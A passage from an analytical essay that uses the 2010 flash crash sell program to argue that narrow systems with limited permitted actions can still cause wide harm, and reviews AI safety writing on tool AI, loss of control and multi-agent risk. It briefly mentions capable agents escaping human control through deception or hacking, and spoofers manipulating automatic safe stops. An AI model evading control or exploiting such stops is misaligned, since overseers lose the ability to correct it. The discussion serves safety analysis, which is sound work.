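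The sell program sent its orders without waiting for anyone's approval, so it was not a tool in Karnofsky's sense. It was hardly an agent either, because it only calculated 9% of recent trading volume and compared no alternatives. The crash therefore does not refute Karnofsky, and it fits his remark that conventional wisdom considers it extremely dangerous to let a computer act before one is very sure of the result. But the danger in 2010 came almost entirely from carrying out the action, because the program did so little calculation first.

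The fund could have used a tool that displayed "sell 2,700 contracts" every minute and waited for a person to click, but sparing people that work is one reason to use an execution algorithm. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which discusses proposals for less agentic AI, describes the same pressure toward autonomy in newer systems and predicts that the most influential ones will be fully autonomous.

A system that only displays an answer can also cause harm. The policy brief *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) describes a hypothetical wildfire near Los Angeles. An overturned truck blocks the freeway, and navigation apps direct drivers to side roads that look clear because the residents have evacuated. The fire then traps the cars. Like Karnofsky's tool, the apps only display an answer, and drivers are free to ignore it. Their flaw resembles that of the 2010 rule, because both rely on a sign that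 is usually but not always reliable. An empty road usually means a fast route, and heavy volume usually means the market can absorb a sale.

In a more recent version of the argument, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023, revised March 2025) wants to prevent AI that is at once highly capable, general and autonomous. According to the chapter *Engineering the future* in Keep The Future Human, the least problematic systems have only one of these properties, such as a system that is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable, "like an auction bidding bot". An execution algorithm is very nearly an auction bidding bot, since an order book is a continuous auction.

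In a talk summarised in Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, Max Tegmark of MIT uses the same three properties and calls systems with one or two of them controllable tools. One reason, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025), is that systems that predict protein structures or play chess, however well, are unlikely to have the general knowledge they would need to escape human control.

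These writers mainly want to prevent a loss of control over very capable machines, and a badly paced sale of futures is not evidence about that risk. Aguirre also warns that tools aren't inherently safe. He compares a chainsaw, which is dangerous in careless hands, with a pet tiger, which is dangerous in anyone's. The crash contradicts the broader conclusion, easily drawn from such rankings, that a narrow system with a harmless goal needs little further restriction.

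### Confining actions and confining effects

The case against the broader claim runs as follows:

1. The program could send and cancel sell orders and do nothing else.
2. It could trade one product on one exchange, and only until it had sold 75,000 contracts.
3. It did not learn, plan or predict anything.
4. The fund that ran it wanted to hedge and lost money when the price fell.
5. The program was nevertheless the largest single source of net selling in the minutes before a crash that spread far beyond its own market. Many of the nearly 8,000 shares and funds that traded in the US that day fell 5% or more before recovering, according to the September report by CFTC and SEC staff.

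Points 1 and 2 describe tight limits on action, but apart from the total, they restrict only the kind of action. The effect of a permitted action also depends on factors such as its size, its speed, the state of the market when it arrives and that market's links to others.

A list of permitted actions does not account for how many buy orders are waiting when an algorithm sells. At 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts remained, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day, so the morning book must have held roughly 100,000. An order to sell 1,000 contracts would have used up about 1% of the waiting bids in the morning and more than 95% of them at 2:45:28.

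The program traded only one product, but its effects spread to the stock market because arbitrageurs who bought its futures sold shares against them. Aguirre gives AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as an example of a capable but narrow system. The bidding bot is also narrow, but its bids and offers change the price that everyone else faces, whereas AlphaGo's moves affect nothing outside the game.

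The distinction also matters for newer designs that keep the most capable part of a system passive. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets out a framework in which one component only makes predictions. Separate software around it may search, query databases or run other operations under explicit, audited criteria, and only when this reduces the error on the question at hand. That rule restricts the purpose of an action, but a query made only to gather information can still overload a server, so the audited criteria would also need to cover rate and load. The paper leaves the design of agents with tool use to later work.

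### How AI safety writers have used the crash

The best-known use of the case is a two-page box in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. Bostrom describes the sell program and attributes the downward spiral to the feedback loop between trading volume and the program's pace.

Bostrom tells this story more confidently than the trading records justify, since most of the surge in volume probably came from other trading. He also writes that high-frequency traders began to withdraw, which is truer of the share market than of the E-mini, where they traded heavily until the halt.

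Bostrom draws several lessons from the crash. Simple components can produce complicated and unexpected effects when they interact. Sensible professionals can give a program an instruction that rests on a normally sound assumption, and the program will keep following the instruction after the assumption has failed. Safety mechanisms sometimes have to act automatically, as the exchange's pause did, because events move too quickly for people to respond.

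The lesson about assumptions is the most secure because it holds no matter how much of the crash the program caused. The lesson about automatic safeguards rests mostly on the timing of a single pause in trading. Bostrom calls the story a digression. He writes that the programs were not particularly intelligent and that the threat they posed was "fundamentally different" from the one his book is about.

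HSToday, a homeland security publication, calls the "Flash Crash" of the New York Stock Exchange an AI accident. This description is doubtful because the sale and the first steep fall took place in Chicago's futures market, and the program contained no AI in today's sense. *Incident 28* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI, has larger problems. It lists Sarao, Waddell & Reed and Barclays Capital together as the alleged developers and deployers of "an AI system", which groups a man who pleaded guilty to spoofing with a fund that was hedging. It also gives overfitting, in which a model matches its training data too closely, as a possible technical failure, but the sell program had no training data.

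Research on negative side effects, meaning damage to something that a system's instructions leave out, fits the program better. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, gives the standard example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. Arnold and Toner group such cases under failures of specification, in which a system pursues something subtly different from what its operator intended. In one of their invented cases, software adjusts a power company's output to profit from high prices during a heat wave. Its instructions leave out wear on the turbines, and dozens of them fail, causing a wave of blackouts.

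The 9% rule left out price in much the same way. But the power company would want its turbines protected, while a fund has little reason of its own to consider the losses of other investors who sell at the bottom. A failure of specification therefore explains what happened to the fund better than what happened to everyone else.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) address that gap in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They argue that the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents overlooks harm from technologies that "behave just as intended". Their example is Europe's railways in 1914, whose interlocking timetables required rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation and, on one reading, helped bring on a war that few people wanted. They write that, for an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what triggered the slide.

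Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not discuss the flash crash, but their test for structural risk can be applied to it. They ask whether the risk would have stayed about the same if one party had behaved differently. A slower sale by the fund on 6 May would probably have prevented that afternoon's crash, or at least made it milder, so one party's behaviour did matter. But the thin order book, the intermediaries' small holdings and the arbitrageurs' limits would still have been there for the next large seller. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on their article, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, so that accidents and misuse can have structural causes too. On that view, the crash can be explained by both the fund's behaviour and the market's structure.

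Recent work on many interacting AI systems often cites the flash crash as an example. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) attribute the surge in volume to high-frequency trading algorithms. They add that, according to later research, these algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. The evidence fits this second claim better than the first, since the mixed group of opportunistic traders traded more than the high-frequency firms during the fall.

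*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adapts the same case study and notes that the cause was algorithms, not AI agents. It predicts that autonomous agents will have more flexible ways to exploit such situations, and perhaps to cause instability on purpose. That worry is reasonable, but the 2010 precedent for it would be Sarao's trading, not the fund's. Both accounts focus on the fast, profit-seeking traders. The sell program, the simplest system involved and the only one whose exact instructions are public, is better evidence that instability can occur without anyone seeking it.

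The summary in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) is closer to the official findings. It attributes the crash to a single large order and later selling by high-frequency algorithms, and calls the result algorithmic collision. But it does not make clear that a program set the pace of the large order, which is what makes the case informative about automation. It then presents the crash as a precedent for a gradual loss of human control, because automated trading had spread through markets for years before anything went wrong. Automated trading did spread slowly, but the trading halt and the cancelled trades suggest that people lost control for minutes and then regained it.

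These lessons apply whether or not the sell program counts as AI. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) includes deterministic software, such as a heating controller, among the agents whose interactions can endanger a whole system. The sell program, which followed a rule to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, belongs in that class.

### Objections to the counterexample

Someone at the fund picked the rule, set the rate at 9% and left out a price limit, so a defender of narrow systems can blame the crash on poor human judgement. That is right about responsibility, but it does little for the safety argument, which relies on the human decision as a safeguard. The person decided once, at 2:32, and the program then recalculated its sales for about 20 minutes as the market changed. Asking for approval every minute would have given someone about 20 chances to notice the falling price. It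 might not have helped much, since Citigroup's trader in 2022 overrode hundreds of warnings and confirmed the true total. Aguirre wants people to keep the key decisions throughout a tool's use. By that standard, the fund had handed over one of them, how fast to sell in the conditions of the moment.

Another reply is that a person selling just as fast would have had the same effect. This is probably true, as the brief futures crash of 22 October 1987 suggests. The case therefore shows that narrow permission to act is no protection, whether a person or a program holds it, but not that automation is specially dangerous. Automation still mattered because it made very fast selling as easy as slow selling. The fund's earlier sale, which people carried out partly by hand, had been far slower.

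A more serious difficulty is that the causes of the crash are disputed. Christian Borch, who studies algorithmic finance, describes explanations ranging from flaws in market structure to parallels with algorithm failures such as Knight Capital's. No study establishes that the crash would not have happened without the program, and if the program played only a minor part, the crash is a poor example of a narrow system doing great harm.

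Even if the sell program was not the main cause of the crash, many of the other possible causes were also narrow systems. The high-frequency programs, stop-loss orders and trading firms' automatic pauses all followed simple rules, and the last two existed to protect their owners from losses. Blaming these systems instead weakens the lesson about the sell program but leaves the broader lesson about narrow systems largely intact. That broader lesson would fail only if the crash came mainly from worried people or from Sarao's deception, and the evidence for Sarao as the main cause is weak. The causal evidence is stronger for Citigroup's mistaken basket, which also involved a narrow algorithm that performed as the firm expected.

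The fall also reversed within about half an hour, which is evidence for confinement. The exchange's halt probably helped stop the fall. The limit on the order's size cannot have stopped it, because the program still had some 40,000 contracts to sell when the price reached its low. Since the halt responded to the state of the market, the recovery mostly supports confining a system's effects.

There is little reason to expect such recoveries outside financial markets. Prices can return to their old level once buyers decide that nothing fundamental has changed, and exchanges can cancel trades, but the broken turbines Arnold and Toner describe would stay broken. Even in 2010 the reversal was incomplete, because investors who had sold at bad but not extreme prices kept their losses.

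The last objection is that we can learn little about capable agents from a program with no model of the world. The dangers that Bengio and colleagues describe involve planning, deception, persuasion and hacking, and a rule that follows volume can do none of these. The 2012 debate also concerned planners. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute treated Karnofsky's proposal as a kind of "planning Oracle", a system that gives its users plans. The objection is correct about these dangers, and the crash provides no evidence about how likely a capable system is to pursue harmful aims.

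A more capable agent might even have prevented this failure, since it could have watched the order book and stopped selling. Whether it would have stopped depends on its instructions and on whose losses it was told to count. The sell program had no dangerous abilities and still took part in a crash, so the absence of such abilities does not show that a system is safe. People who assess more capable agents therefore have to check both whether an agent would try to cause harm and how much harm its permitted actions could cause if it did not try.

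### Which safety measures the case supports

Limits on the size and rate of actions are the simplest measures. They do not depend on the system's goal, and engineers can check them. Aguirre asks that an autonomous system come with a guarantee limiting its scope of action. The guarantee would state a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as in other safety-critical fields. He hopes mathematical proof can supply some of these reasons, and notes that such proof is already feasible for short programs and simple properties.

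The sell program was short, so it would be easy to prove that it would never sell more than, say, 500 contracts in a minute. At that rate the whole order would have taken two and a half hours. But nobody could prove in the same way that the E-mini would fall by less than 1% as a result, because that depends on the other traders. People have to infer such effects from a model of the market, which may be wrong.

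The case also supports conditions tied to the state of the environment, because a fixed rate suits some days better than others. A hypothetical rule could let a program sell 9% of volume but never more in a minute than 5% of the buy orders waiting in the book. With about 100,000 contracts waiting in the morning, the cap would have been 5,000 a minute, well above the program's average pace during the fall. By 2:30 p.m., after depth had dropped 55%, the cap would have been a little over 2,000, and at 2:45:28 about 50. The rule would have changed little on a normal day and nearly stopped the selling at the worst moment.

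A safe stop that relies on buy orders can be manipulated, because a spoofer who wanted the program to sell quickly could fill the book with bids and then cancel them. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), on the validation of AI agents, separates traditional safety work, such as hazard analysis and safe stops, from security work against deliberate manipulation, and warns that covering one does not cover the other. A safe stop therefore also has to work when someone feeds the system false information. Stopping also leaves a hedging fund exposed. *Beyond Component Testing* mentions handing control to a person as an alternative, but that works only if somebody is there to take over, as Citigroup's missed alerts illustrate.

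People also loosen limits that get in their way. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a fatal crash in 2018 in which an Uber self-driving car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Citigroup's staff had a better reason to loosen their price limit in 2020, but they did not review it afterwards. A limit tied to market conditions should need less adjusting by hand, which is another reason to use one.

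The remaining measure is to test a system together with its surroundings. The sell program would have passed a test on its own, because its task was to sell 75,000 contracts at about 9% of volume and it roughly did so. Arnold and Toner name several conditions that make accidents more likely, including systems that act too quickly for people to intervene, systems so complex that one part's behaviour has "ripple effects" on the rest, and many copies of one system running at once, so that a single flaw appears everywhere. A useful test of a participation algorithm would therefore put several copies into one simulated market, with intermediaries that stop buying and arbitrageurs that cannot take on more trades.

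Such a test is hard to build because the simulated traders must behave realistically in conditions that rarely occur. Gao and colleagues could tune their artificial market to the crash only because it had already happened. Simulation can still show which settings matter, and their finding about the speed of buyers suggests changing the market as well as the seller.

Michael Wellman (2016), a computer scientist who studies trading agents, included the flash crash in slides on instability among trading algorithms. He suggested that markets match orders at intervals, perhaps once a second, instead of continuously, and hide incoming orders until each interval ends. Traders would then gain little from being a few milliseconds faster, which he said could make markets more stable. This would not have stopped a sale that lasted 20 minutes, but it would have made the fund's buyers and the fast sellers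 trade at the same intervals.
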